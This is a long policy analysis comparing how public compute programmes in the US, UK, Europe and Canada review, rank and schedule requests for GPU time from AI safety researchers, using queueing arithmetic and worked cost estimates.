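The method that takes the least work is to compare each request with a list of topics. This can be a yes-or-no eligibility check, with no ranking. In the open access call, UKRI staff make this check before expert review, and for Gateway one member of the delivery team reads the whole application. Checking the topic takes minutes, so most of the wait comes from other steps. In 2024, NAIRR's reviewers judged fit with the theme along with everything else, and applicants got answers every two weeks (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2024). The usual error is to admit people who have copied the list's vocabulary. A closed list also rejects new kinds of safety work.

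Self-declaration adds no delay before the award, because the applicant simply states that the work is safety research and the allocating body audits some projects later. NAIRR has not relied on self-declaration, but in 2024 it already collected much of what an auditor would need: a public abstract, short updates after one and three months, and a three-page final report. The drawback is that the allocating body cannot recover GPU hours that a team used before the audit.

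An expert panel catches more false claims but takes longer. UK AISI's *How to apply* scheduled one week in the Alignment Project's first round for screening short expressions of interest for relevance and quality. The full process was due to take eight to ten weeks from the deadline, including about four for shortlisted teams to improve their proposals with an assigned sponsor. Only a small part of that time was set aside for deciding what counted as safety. Experts also make mistakes, and Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks measured something separate from capability.

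Some invented numbers show when a panel is worth the wait. Suppose an allocating body makes 100 awards of 10,000 GPU hours each on self-declaration, and ten go to projects that are not safety research. A panel would stop eight of the ten but add four weeks:

Hours saved: 8 × 10,000 = 80,000 GPU hours.

Time lost by the 90 genuine projects: 90 × 4 = 360 project-weeks.

A review panel delays projects by a combined 45 weeks for each bad award it prevents. That is too much delay to save 10,000 hours of compute. A panel would be easy to justify for awards of 1.4 million hours, because the same delay would save 140 times as much compute.

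The last method is to approve a person or institution instead of each project. AISI's track works this way, and so does the dedicated AIRR access that UKRI gives to its Turing AI fellows. Once someone is approved, checking eligibility doesn't delay their later projects. But an approved institution may use its compute hours for something other than safety, and everyone else is automatically excluded, even if their project is excellent.

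### Who is left out

Rules about employment can exclude a safety researcher before anyone reads her proposal. For Gateway, UKRI requires the project lead to be under contract with an eligible organisation until after the project ends, and it does not accept Gmail addresses. Someone living on a personal grant would struggle to meet either condition. For the largest awards, academic leads must be lecturers or the equivalent, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. That rules out PhD students as leads, although they were the majority in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey.

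Foreign nationals face fewer formal barriers than people who live abroad. NAIRR's users must be based at an American organisation, but only a few of its resources require citizenship. In 2024 applicants had to list the citizenship of team members who needed accounts, because some machines were at restricted federal facilities. AIRR's 2025 science call required applicants to be in the UK for the whole project.

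Companies' eligibility varies by programme and call. The UK government limited AIRR's summer 2025 launch call to universities and public research organisations, while the *Cloud access call* a year later was only for small and medium-sized businesses. NAIRR says commercial organisations "may be eligible", but all users must make their results openly available. That condition can also deter a university team whose work might uncover a reliable way to make models assist with cyberattacks.

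Of these schemes, the Alignment Project covers the narrowest subject and accepts the widest range of applicants. Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world can apply, subject to due diligence. However, UK AISI normally pays grants monthly in arrears and considers an advance only in exceptional circumstances, so a small team needs enough savings to cover its first month's wages.

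## How requests are filed and how long an answer takes

Most allocating bodies sort requests by size into tiers, each with its own paperwork and kind of review. A small request may need only a paragraph and a quick check by staff, while a very large one needs a full proposal and review by a panel of experts, because a mistake would waste far more computing time. ACCESS, NAIRR, AIRR and EuroHPC, which allocates supercomputer time across Europe, all use tiers. They take from two working days to several months to answer.

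### ACCESS

A researcher applying to ACCESS fills in an online form and chooses one of the four tiers in ACCESS's *Project Types*. The three smaller tiers give credits, which she can exchange for time on different machines. Explore offers up to 400,000 credits and requires only a project overview. Discover offers 1.5 million and requires a one-page proposal. For both, staff confirm that the applicant is eligible and that the machines suit the work. Accelerate offers 3 million credits and requires a three-page proposal, which experts review on its merits. Maximize has no upper limit. It requires a proposal of up to ten pages, and its panel accepts requests only every six months.

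A graduate student who wants to study how an open model behaves when it detects a test can apply to ACCESS, which lets graduate students lead Explore and Discover projects under an adviser's guidance. For an Explore project, she submits an abstract and typically gets a decision within two weeks. If approved, she receives up to half of the tier's credits and asks to exchange them for hours on a particular machine. The centre that runs the machine can approve, change or decline the exchange. To get the other half of her credits, she files a progress report of up to three pages, and ACCESS generally decides on that within two weeks too. Releasing the credits in halves makes a light review less risky, because a project that makes no progress never receives its full allowance.

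ACCESS also avoids reviewing the same science twice. If a project already has a grant awarded after expert review of its merit, ACCESS's reviewers assess only the computing plan and whether it fits the grant. A student without such a grant can still apply, but reviewers then assess the scientific merit too, and they scrutinize larger requests more closely.

ACCESS received 1,167 requests in its first year, which began in September 2022, and approved over 93% of them. It reported that a "typical" project took less than two weeks from filing a request to its first recorded use of a machine. Allocating bodies seldom report this full turnaround time, which includes account set-up. ACCESS did not define "typical", though, and the figure probably describes the small tiers, which anyone can apply to at any time.

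*Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) found that the slow tier, the Maximize panel, still awarded most of the computing capacity in the programme's first 16 months. Under XSEDE, the programme that ACCESS replaced, the equivalent board met every quarter. The redesign therefore made small requests easier but doubled the time between deadlines for large ones.

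ACCESS advises holders of Maximize awards to apply for renewal about three months before their award runs out, which suggests that review takes roughly that long. A new applicant also waits three months, on average, for the next deadline, so she would get an answer about six months after she was ready to apply, or nine if she had just missed a round. If the panel rejects her request, she has to wait for the next round to submit a revised one, because ACCESS doesn't allow appeals for that purpose. ACCESS suggests starting with a smaller project in the meantime, but that doesn't help applicants whose first useful experiment needs hundreds of chips rather than a few.

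### NAIRR

NAIRR's main research route asks for a proposal of up to three pages. Dahan and colleagues report that researchers can file at any time and that reviewers go through the proposals about once a month, with a soft deadline on the 15th. At least two people read each proposal, with the number depending on its size and complexity. A committee with a member from every organisation that supplies resources matches approved projects to machines, and may change the amount or machine requested. Successful applicants hear within three months. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks, so the longest turnaround on these figures is about 16 weeks.

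One entry in NAIRR's FAQ gives a month for a decision, and another gives three months, citing the volume of requests. In 2024 the pilot sent out answers every two weeks, so growing demand has probably slowed the process.

About a page of the proposal estimates how much compute the project needs, and many applicants do this badly. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives a weak example that asked for 18,000 hours on nodes with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU hours. The applicants cited earlier experiments that had used 1,000 to 2,000 GPU hours, but did not show how they calculated the request from those figures. In a better example, the applicants had measured that training their model once took about 500 GPU hours. They then listed the number of training runs for each of four tasks, so a reviewer could check the total in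 a few minutes.

Someone who has never used such a machine has no measurements on which to base a request, so NAIRR offers start-up projects, which give a small amount of time on a single resource for up to three months. The applicant fills in a form, with an optional extra page, and gets an answer within two weeks. She can then time a few runs and use the results in her full request. If she does everything in sequence, two weeks for the start-up decision, three months of testing and 16 weeks for the main request add up to about seven months.

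NAIRR also tells researchers to apply only when they are ready to use the resources immediately. This rule is awkward because the wait may be almost four months, and a safety team has to keep its software and staff ready throughout.

### AIRR

AIRR gives small awards through Gateway and, for smaller firms, Rapid Access. For Gateway, UKRI releases hours in fortnightly batches and estimates that a successful applicant will have access a month after filing. Waiting for the next batch adds only a week on average, so other steps account for most of that month. UKRI has to send a formal offer letter, with a subsidy notice where the law requires one. The project lead gets a link to the project only after returning an equality monitoring form, and cannot postpone the start once she has the link. UKRI doesn't carry unsuccessful applications over to the next batch, so those applicants have to apply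 again.

Rapid Access is meant to be quicker. UKRI aims to review applications every week and give access within two weeks. Its more detailed guidance for the same route, updated in November 2025, lists monthly reviews and a maximum wait of two months. The route has probably become faster, since the two-week figure comes from a page updated in October 2026, but a firm planning an experiment should not have to guess which document is out of date.

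Applications go through a series of compliance checks, which Sadaf Alam, of the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, describes in the talk *AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026). The applicant supplies the information, the allocating body assesses it, the owner of the capacity approves it, and the computing centre does its own checks before opening access. A single online portal manages these steps for the machines in Bristol and Cambridge and automates them as far as possible. About 900 projects came through the portal between its launch in July 2025 and February 2026. Alam says the aim is to get from idea to access in "days to weeks, not months or years", but this is a design target rather than a measured time.

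Large AIRR awards have fixed deadlines. Through its Innovator route, described in the notice *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, UKRI offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU hours and expected applicants to have used a small award already. Teams that had not would spend the first month on trial. UKRI would release the rest of their hours once they had shown that their work could run at scale, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU hours. UKRI closed applications on 16 January 2026 and allowed projects to start between 16 February and 13 March, 31 to 56 days later.

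The *AI open access call* that summer covered the same kind of work, with much larger awards. It closed on 17 July, and the earliest start date was 24 August, 38 days later. That is quick for expert review of such large awards, and UKRI managed it by having applicants review one another's proposals, a method called distributed peer review. Each applicant scores up to five proposals, and UKRI automatically rejects anyone who doesn't return the reviews on time. It puts reviewers in separate pools so that their scores can't affect the ranking of their own proposals.

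The 38 days do not include the wait for a call to open. The two deadlines were six months apart, so a researcher with an idea in late July would have had to wait for the next call, perhaps until the following January.

### EuroHPC's AI Factories

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European public body that buys supercomputers and allocates time on them, promises the fastest answers of the four. Its AI Factories are supercomputing centres with staff who help AI users. They have three application routes for industry, and EuroHPC has a separate one for science.

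Playground is for start-ups, small firms and beginners. Staff take applications in the order they arrive, check eligibility and technical feasibility, and finish within two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). Every award is 5,000 GPU hours, according to slides by EuroHPC JU (2025), so nobody has to check the applicant's estimate. More experienced firms can use Fast Lane, which offers up to 50,000 GPU hours for up to three months. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* lists an approval time of four working days.

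The third industrial route, Large Scale, covers requests for 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU hours, which experts review. There are two cut-offs a month, and decisions come two weeks after each, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*. A firm that is ready to apply would therefore wait, on average, about a week for the next cut-off and another two for an answer.

University researchers wait longer. On the science route, EuroHPC JU sets a cut-off roughly every two months and promises access within a month of it (*Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*, 2025). A researcher who applied on 1 July 2026, just after one cut-off, would have had to wait for the next on 1 September and might not have had access until 1 October. Awards last six months according to the call, but twelve according to later slides by EuroHPC JU (2026).

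This difference is hard to defend. A company can get a decision on 2 million GPU hours in about three weeks, while a university group asking for far less may wait three months. EuroHPC can evidently get expert reviews done quickly, and it could hold cut-offs for scientists just as often. As a result of the difference, a European start-up testing the safety of a newly released open model is much better placed than a university laboratory doing the same work.

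EuroHPC also has a Development route with monthly cut-offs. EuroHPC JU says access takes at most two to three weeks from submission, but a researcher who files the day after a cut-off waits about a month before anyone evaluates her request.

EuroHPC's general science routes, which are not specific to AI, are much slower. Regular Access has two cut-offs in 2026, and an answer takes up to four months after each, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU's Regular Access call open for European researchers* (LUMI is a supercomputer in Finland). Extreme Scale, for the largest projects, also has two cut-offs a year, and EuroHPC JU allows six months for peer review. Someone ready to apply at a random time would wait about nine months on average, including the wait for the next cut-off.

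### The routes side by side

The table leaves out EuroHPC's general science routes. Its last column is nearly empty because almost all the stated times are targets, estimates or promises.

| Route | Largest award | Paperwork | Reviewer | Stated time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | 400,000 credits | Abstract | Staff | About 2 weeks | Under 2 weeks for a "typical" ACCESS project |
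| ACCESS Discover | 1.5 million credits | 1 page | Staff | About 2 weeks | As above |
| ACCESS Accelerate | 3 million credits | 3 pages | Experts | About 2 weeks | – |
| ACCESS Maximize | No limit | Up to 10 pages | Expert panel | Twice a year, with perhaps 3 months' review | – |
| NAIRR start-up | Small, capped | Form, optional page | Not stated | 2 weeks for a decision | – |
| NAIRR research | Varies by resource | Up to 3 pages | At least 2 reviewers, then matching committee | Up to 3 months, plus 1–3 weeks' set-up | – |
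| AIRR Gateway | 10,000 GPU hours | Form and written answers | One staff member | 1 month | – |
| AIRR Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU hours | Form and written answers | One staff member | 2 weeks at most | – |
| AIRR open access call | 1.4 million GPU hours | Form and written answers | Fellow applicants | 38 days from deadline to earliest start | – |
| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 GPU hours | Brief application | Eligibility and technical check | 2 working days | – |
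| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 50,000 GPU hours | Application | Technical check | 4 working days | – |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | 2.4 million GPU hours | Proposal | Experts | 2 weeks after cut-off | – |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Varies by machine | Proposal | Experts | Up to 1 month after cut-off | – |

The size of a request explains only part of the variation in how long an answer takes. EuroHPC's Large Scale route handles requests more than a hundred times the size of a Gateway award, yet its stated response time is shorter. The number of separate steps and the gap between deadlines also affect the wait.

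### How deadlines and queues cause delay

A reviewer can probably read three pages in half an hour, but the answer can still take three months because of two separate waits, one for a deadline and one in a queue.

If researchers become ready to apply at times spread evenly over the year, they wait on average half the gap between deadlines. A weekly deadline adds three and a half days, a monthly one half a month, and a six-monthly one three months. Turnaround time, counted from filing, leaves out much of this wait because people who know about a deadline tend to file just before it. A body with six-monthly deadlines could accurately report a three-month turnaround even if its users waited an average of six months between being ready to apply and getting an answer.

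Deadlines are useful when there isn't enough capacity for everyone, because they let a panel compare requests side by side. An eligibility check involves no comparison, so it doesn't need a deadline.

The queue is harder to see. Suppose an allocating body can review μ requests a month and receives λ requests a month, where λ is smaller than μ. In the simplest model of a queue, the average number of requests waiting or under review is:

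λ ÷ (μ − λ)

A general rule called Little's law states that this number must equal the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request spends in the system. Dividing by λ therefore gives the average time:

average time = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

For a body that can review 100 requests a month, with 30 days in a month:

| Requests arriving per month | Average number waiting or under review | Average time |
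|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 1.5 days |
| 95 | 19 | 6 days |
| 99 | 99 | 30 days |

An increase from 80 requests a month to 99 is only about a quarter, but it makes the wait for an answer twenty times as long. Requests don't arrive evenly, and reviewers who run out of work in a quiet week can't save the unused time for a busy one. At 80 requests a month they have room for 20 extra reviews and soon catch up after a rush, but at 99 they have room for only one and can take many months.

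The model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently. It also assumes that one team reviews them one at a time in order of arrival, that most reviews are short but a few are very long, that nobody withdraws, and that the load stays the same for a long time. Real schemes break all of these assumptions to some degree. If all reviews were equally long, the average would fall from 30 days to about 15, which is a good argument for standard forms. A scheme that started with no backlog and then received 99 requests a month would need years to reach the 30-day average. But deadlines make requests arrive in bunches, which lengthens the queue.

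The model also gives no average wait when requests exceed capacity. If 110 requests arrive each month and reviewers can handle 100, the backlog grows by ten a month and reaches 120 after a year. A new applicant then waits 36 days, and the wait keeps growing until the body hires more reviewers or people stop applying.

None of the four programmes has published enough data to test this. NAIRR says volume has slowed its decisions, which is consistent with reviewers working close to their limit. But the delay could equally come from the matching committee, which has to coordinate with every supplier.

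### Ways to shorten the queue

The same formula shows that a little spare capacity can greatly shorten the average time to an answer. If a body that receives 99 requests a month raises its capacity from 100 reviews to 105, the average falls from 30 days to five. Without the extra reviewers, researchers are left idle, and there are many more researchers than reviewers. A finance department may still see the extra reviewers as waste, because they will sometimes have nothing to do.

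Tiers do even more. Suppose 60 of those 99 monthly requests are small enough for staff to approve after an eligibility check, which leaves 39 for the expert panel. The allocating body could halve the panel's capacity to 50 reviews a month and still get the average time for large requests down to:

1 ÷ (50 − 39) = 1/11 of a month, or about 2.7 days.

People may split a large project into several small requests to avoid the panel. To prevent this, ACCESS generally allows one project per grant and asks researchers without a grant to combine their work into a single request. UKRI does not limit how many Gateway applications a researcher can make, but each must stand alone. A determined applicant could probably get around that rule, and no one would notice without comparing her applications, although little compute is at stake while each award is only 10,000 GPU hours.

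Britain's distributed peer review is another way to avoid a queue. Applicants review each other's proposals, up to five each, so reviewing capacity grows with demand, whereas a standing panel has the same capacity whether 50 people apply or 500. The extra work falls on the applicants, who each have to read several proposals that may be outside their field. This seems reasonable to ask of someone who wants a million GPU hours, but it would be excessive for an award of 10,000.

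Specialist reviewers would be better at judging which projects count as safety research, but a small separate team is more exposed to sudden rushes of requests. A single reviewer who can handle ten requests a month and receives eight takes 15 days on average to answer a request. Ten such reviewers sharing 80 requests a month are equally busy but take under four days on average, because a new request has to wait only if all ten are occupied. A separate safety panel would therefore need more spare capacity than a general one to answer at the same speed. Alternatively, specialists could join the general pool and take the safety requests first.

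### The COVID-19 consortium

The best-known precedent for fast expert review is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the White House announced in March 2020. Federal laboratories, universities and technology companies offered free time on their supercomputers for research on the virus. Scientists sent a short proposal through a single website. A panel of experts judged its scientific promise and computing needs, and consortium members then matched each approved project with a suitable machine. Decisions took days instead of months, and the consortium supported more than 100 projects.

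NAIRR follows the same steps as the consortium (short proposal, expert review and matching) but allows up to three months for them, so the steps themselves do not make the process slow. The consortium covered one subject, so its reviewers could compare similar proposals, and busy experts were willing to put other work aside because of the emergency. It was also small. ACCESS approved more than 1,000 requests in its first year, and volunteers would not keep up that pace for long.

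An AI safety scheme could use the same method when needed, such as when an important open model is released. The allocating body would have to recruit reviewers in advance, agree with them how many days a year they would be on call, and reserve some machine time. Without reserved machine time, a team could get approval within three days and then wait two months for chips.

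## Choosing when good requests exceed capacity

Faster review doesn't create more chips. In 2025 Canadian researchers asked for 2.25 times as much GPU capacity as their national computing platform had, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which holds a yearly competition for large awards. Applications scored 3.9 out of 5 on average, so rejecting the bad ones would probably not have closed the gap. An allocating body in that position has to turn down or shrink projects that it would like to support. It could have experts rank the requests, cut every award, draw lots, let applicants review each other or give the decision to one person. (It could also charge a price, but that favours teams with money.)

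### Ranking by a panel

Usually, experts score each proposal and a panel ranks them. The allocating body then grants requests in full from the top down until the hours run out.

In Canada's competition, faculty members submit proposals of up to ten pages. Staff check that each project suits the machine and that its estimate of computing time is sensible, while more than 100 volunteer academics in ten subject committees score the proposals. The Alliance uses the scores to help decide how much of each request to grant, rather than simply accepting the proposals above a cutoff.

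The Alliance counts GPU capacity in reference units, because some chips are much faster than others. An H100 counts as 12.2 units and a 40-gigabyte A100 as 4. In H100s, the 2025 results look like this:

| | Reference units for a year | Equivalent in H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 43,862 | about 3,600 |
| Available | 19,475 | about 1,600 |
| Awarded | 13,673 | about 1,120 |

The awards covered 31% of the capacity that applicants requested. The Alliance could have covered 44% by awarding all its capacity, but it left about 30% unawarded. Any researcher with an account can run jobs when there is room, without entering the competition.

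The Digital Research Alliance of Canada had about three times as much GPU capacity in 2025 as in 2024, but requests nearly doubled, so the share of demand it met rose only from 21% to 31%. That share had ranged from 15% to 39% between 2016 and 2024, according to the Alliance's *2024 Resource Allocations Competition Results*. Some of the extra requests in 2025 may have come from researchers who had previously thought it pointless to ask.

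The process is slow. For the 2026 round of the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's Resource Allocation Competition (RAC), the Alliance's *RAC application guide* set a deadline of 4 November 2025. Its *RAC Fast Track Application Guide* gave late March for results and early April for the new allocations, about five months after the deadline. Because there is one round a year, researchers also wait an average of six months for a deadline, so the total wait is about eleven months. Holders of existing awards can renew with a short progress report and a technical review, which saves work but follows the same timetable.

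Critics of panels object that experts can't reliably separate proposals of similar quality. Suppose three reviewers score each proposal, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. If one proposal is truly 0.1 points better than another, the weaker one will come out ahead about 40% of the time. If the true gap is a full point, that happens less than 1% of the time. A panel is therefore good at identifying weak and outstanding proposals, but its ordering of those near the cut-off is close to chance.

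A safety scheme would have to score a project's importance as well as its quality. In 2025, Canadian reviewers scored projects on scientific excellence, feasibility and use of resources. According to the applicant guide for the 2026 round, reviewers would judge what research a team would do and not why it was important. That probably makes scores more consistent between reviewers, but a safety scheme that did the same could give a careful study of a minor fault more hours than a rougher study of deception.

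### Cutting every award in proportion

The simplest method is to cut every acceptable request by the same proportion. The allocating body divides the available hours by the total hours requested and gives each applicant that fraction of their request. This takes little time once the body knows which requests are acceptable.

Canada uses a more elaborate rule for ordinary processors (CPUs), which *2022 CPU Scaling Functions* (2022) explains with examples from the 2021 competition. An applicant's score determines what fraction of the request they start with. For example, someone who outscored 85% of the others started with about 85% of their request. The Alliance then cut larger amounts further, by 24% in the bracket from 100 to 999 core-years and by 38% above that. (A core-year is one processor core for one year.) Applicants who scored below 3.0 got nothing, and the floor for everyone else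 was 50 core-years.

| Score | Core-years requested | Core-years awarded | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 4,320 | 2,792 | 65% |
| 4.0 | 2,700 | 1,300 | 48% |
| 4.0 | 225 | 158 | 70% |
| 3.0 | 1,900 | 230 | 12% |
| 3.0 | 309 | 115 | 37% |

Of the two applicants who scored 3.0, one asked for six times as much as the other but got only twice as much. For GPUs, the Alliance considers the score, the technical justification, and the team's past GPU use, field and size instead of this formula.

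Cutting every award to fit the available capacity can leave each project with too little compute to finish. Suppose nine safety teams each want to train a model with 6.9 billion weights on altered data, to see whether the alteration makes it deceptive. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that one training run takes 6,144 H100-hours, and each team asks for 9,000 to allow for mistakes. The allocating body has 27,000. If it gives each team a third of its request, each gets 3,000 hours, less than half of what one run needs, and no model is trained. Funding three teams in full would use the same capacity and produce three trained models.

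Many projects are still useful with less than they requested, though. A team that planned to test a model on 9,000 prompts but has capacity for only 3,000 still gets a result, with a margin of error about 1.7 times as wide (√3 ≈ 1.73). An allocating body can find out which projects can be reduced by asking each applicant for the smallest useful amount, and then never awarding less than that. Canada's minimum of 50 core-years partly served this purpose, but it was the same for everyone. If the individual minimums add up to more than the capacity, some applicants will get nothing, and the body will need another way to choose among them.

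Proportional cuts also reward exaggeration. If eight of the nine teams expect a cut to a third and triple their requests, the total rises to 225,000 hours and each team receives 12% of what it requested. The eight get 3,240 hours each and the honest team gets 1,080. The Alliance reports that most GPU applicants ask for too much and then underuse their awards. It attributes this to the difficulty of estimating needs rather than to tactics, but applicants who have seen years of deep cuts have an obvious reason to inflate their requests. The Alliance also considers past use, which is a sensible defence but disadvantages newcomers.

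### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, experts decide only whether each proposal is good enough, and a random draw picks the winners from those that pass. The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used one since 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. The academy's *'Promising' results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) explains that academics still assess whether proposals meet the quality threshold much as they did before. In *The British Academy is trialling a new fairer method*, Swain argued that the lottery was a fairer way to choose from a consistently strong field. He thought small grants were a good place to start because they pay for new ideas and pilot studies.

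The British Academy judged the first three years of its partial randomisation trial a success and extended it to 2028, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made up a larger proportion of both applicants and award holders than before, and the range of universities widened. The Academy's chief executive said rejected applicants accepted the outcome more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

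These are before-and-after comparisons, so the publicity around the trial may account for some of the new applicants. They also cover only who applies and who wins, not whether the research got better or worse.

The lottery has not made the scheme fast. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025) set a deadline of 5 November 2025 and promised results by 15 April 2026, 161 days later, which is about as long as Canada's panels take. A draw takes minutes, but reviewers must first read hundreds of proposals.

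An allocating body that used a lottery would save time only if it also replaced the expert threshold with a quick staff check. If 90 teams passed and there was room for 30, it could announce the winners the same day. It would have to limit each team to one entry, because otherwise people would file many applications to improve their odds, as speculators did in American lotteries for radio licences.

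A draw may reject the best proposal. If 90 teams enter a draw for 30 places, the best one has a two in three chance of losing, which is a waste if reviewers could have identified it. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) avoids this by drawing lots only to break ties. In March 2021, when it first did so for project funding in mathematics, natural science and engineering, the draw affected 9 of 278 proposals, according to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. The foundation says that researchers have generally accepted such decisions. Lots are not meant to replace peer review, according to the Swiss contribution to University of Groningen's *Using lotteries to allocate research funding*.

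The Swiss version suits large compute awards better, because the panel has to read those proposals anyway and can pick out the few that are much better than the rest. For small awards, expert reading takes too much effort for the number of hours awarded, and a plain draw after a staff check would be enough.

### Review by fellow applicants

Distributed peer review, the method of AIRR's 2026 open access call, has a much larger precedent in astronomy. ALMA, a radio telescope array in Chile, adopted it for most proposals in 2021 and asked applicants to review ten other proposals for each one they submitted.

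ALMA's shortage is far worse than Canada's. *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026), from the European Southern Observatory (ESO), one of ALMA's partners, reports record numbers of proposals and of hours requested. It gives a European oversubscription rate of 10.2, meaning that European astronomers asked for about ten hours for every hour available to them. The duty to review has evidently not put many people off applying, but record demand doesn't show that applicants choose well when they review.

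If each applicant reviews ten proposals and one proposal in ten succeeds, applicants write about 100 reviews for every successful proposal. At half an hour per review, that takes about 50 hours. A standing panel that read each proposal three times at the same pace would need only about 15 hours, but the organiser would have to find and keep the panel.

Applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals, and they could gain more by doing so in a small round. Someone who reviews ten proposals out of 1,000 can harm only 1% of her competitors, but someone who reviews five out of 50 can harm about 10%. UKRI's separate reviewer pools remove this motive, but they don't give reviewers a reason to read carefully. Automatic rejection for late reviews only ensures that reviewers submit something.

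The need for secrecy is a more serious difficulty for safety research. A proposal to test safeguards may describe a new way to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and the researchers may not want five other applicants to read it before the developer has fixed the fault. An allocating body could send such proposals to a few vetted staff and keep applicant review for the rest.

### A programme director who decides alone

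A funder can also give one director a budget of hours, a subject and a fixed term, and let the director choose the projects. The director talks to researchers, invites or accepts proposals, and commits the hours without asking a committee. Applicants could get an answer within days, and the director could also approach teams that had not thought of applying.

In the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the British government published in January 2025, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford recommended that AIRR have "programme directors" with significant autonomy over who gets compute. Neither AIRR's Gateway route nor its 2026 open access call works this way.

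In the first round of the Alignment Project, sponsors did part of a director's job by helping shortlisted teams with their proposals, but UK AISI had a separate panel make the decision. It allowed the panel three to five weeks after the full application to decide. The separation is understandable, since someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will find it hard to turn down, but a sponsor with her own budget could have approved the proposal on the day it was ready.

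Whether that speed justifies worse choices depends on how soon the research has to be finished. Suppose a government will decide in twelve months whether to restrict some kind of model, and only research finished by then can inform the decision. A director picks ten projects in the first week, and five turn out to be useful. A panel takes five months to pick ten, and seven turn out to be useful.

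Director: 5 useful projects × 12 months = 60 project-months.

Panel: 7 useful projects × 7 months = 49 project-months.

The panel would need almost nine of its ten chosen projects to be useful to catch up with the director. Without the deadline, the panel's seven useful projects would be worth more than the director's five.

The main worry is that a director may favour friends or a pet theory, and a rejected applicant has no score to dispute. A government can limit favouritism by giving each director only a small share of the total capacity, barring awards to the director's own collaborators, and publishing the amount and reason for every award. It can also appoint two directors with different views of the field, so that a team whose approach one dislikes can apply to the other. Some bias will remain, which is a reason to use directors for urgent work and not to allocate most of the capacity.

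### What competition costs the applicants

The Alignment Project is a useful case because the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the number of applicants at each stage. The fund opened on 30 July 2025 and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects. A government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, announced the awards on 20 February 2026.

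The total awarded is less clear. In its announcement of the awards, AISI gave £27 million as the funding available for alignment research, but its later page, *The Alignment Project*, says the first round awarded more than £27 million. If so, the average award was about £450,000.

The announcement came 163 days (about 23 weeks) after the September deadline, close to the British Academy's 161 days for its lottery. AISI had planned to tell applicants within ten weeks, and successful teams may have heard privately before February.

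About 7.5% of applicants won an award. The cost to applicants of each award is the time one application takes divided by the success rate. If every application had taken ten working days:

800 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 133 working days per award.

That is more than six months of one person's work, most of it by people who got nothing. But it is probably too high for this fund, because the first stage was short. AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set limits of 500 words for the problem statement, 500 for the deliverables and 200 for the budget. Suppose this took two days, and the shortlisted teams each spent one person's full four weeks on the second stage:

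(800 × 2 + 101 × 20) ÷ 60 ≈ 60 working days per award.

The two-stage design saved a lot of work. If all 800 had written full proposals at 20 days each, they would have spent about 267 days per award.

Not all of this time is wasted, since a team can use a careful plan elsewhere, and sponsors helped improve all 101 shortlisted proposals. Unsuccessful applicants might have expected another chance, since a second round in summer 2026 was promised in the February press release, but AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

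At an assumed £400 a day, 60 days of work costs £24,000, a tolerable 5% or so of an average award from the Alignment Project. The same effort would not be worthwhile for AIRR's entry-level award, since 10,000 GPU hours at £2 each are worth only £20,000. The British Academy's lottery has a similar problem. It funds 27% of about 900 applications a round, according to SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias*. If each application takes five days, applicants together spend about 19 days, worth £7,400, for each grant of up to £10,000. A lottery saves applicants time only if the funder also shortens the form.

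Raising the minimum request can also reduce the number of applicants. The Alliance did this in 2024, and anyone seeking GPUs through its competition must now request at least 25 reference units for a year, or about two H100s. Applications fell by 37 that year, then rose by 32 the next. Researchers with smaller needs can use the unawarded capacity without applying, but they get lower priority and no guaranteed amount.

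Canada has removed project competition on three clusters that it reserves for AI. The University of Alberta's *PAICE Allocations and compute scheduling* explains that these clusters are outside the national competition and that their projects fall into four groups based on the researcher's position. Holders of national AI chairs and their teams make up one group, and faculty affiliated with the country's AI institutes make up another. Researchers avoid the ten-page proposal and the five-month wait, but a chair's routine project has a claim to computing hours that an unaffiliated researcher with a better idea may not have.

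## Dividing machine time after the award

An award entitles a team to hours on a machine but doesn't reserve any chips for that team. In its first year, Isambard-AI served about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 people, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026), and they all compete for the same chips. Teams submit their work as jobs, specifying how many chips each job needs and the longest time it may run. A program called a scheduler then selects which waiting job starts next. Isambard-AI uses a scheduler called Slurm, according to *How Isambard works* by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs the machine. This wait comes on top of the turnaround time for requests, so a body that answers requests in two days can still leave researchers waiting for chips.

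### Fair-share scheduling

Under a first-come, first-served rule, a team that submits 500 jobs on Monday morning can hold up everyone who arrives later. Fair-share scheduling moves a group down the queue as it uses more of the machine. SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* gives the simplest version (SchedMD is the company that develops Slurm):

F = 2^(−U/S)

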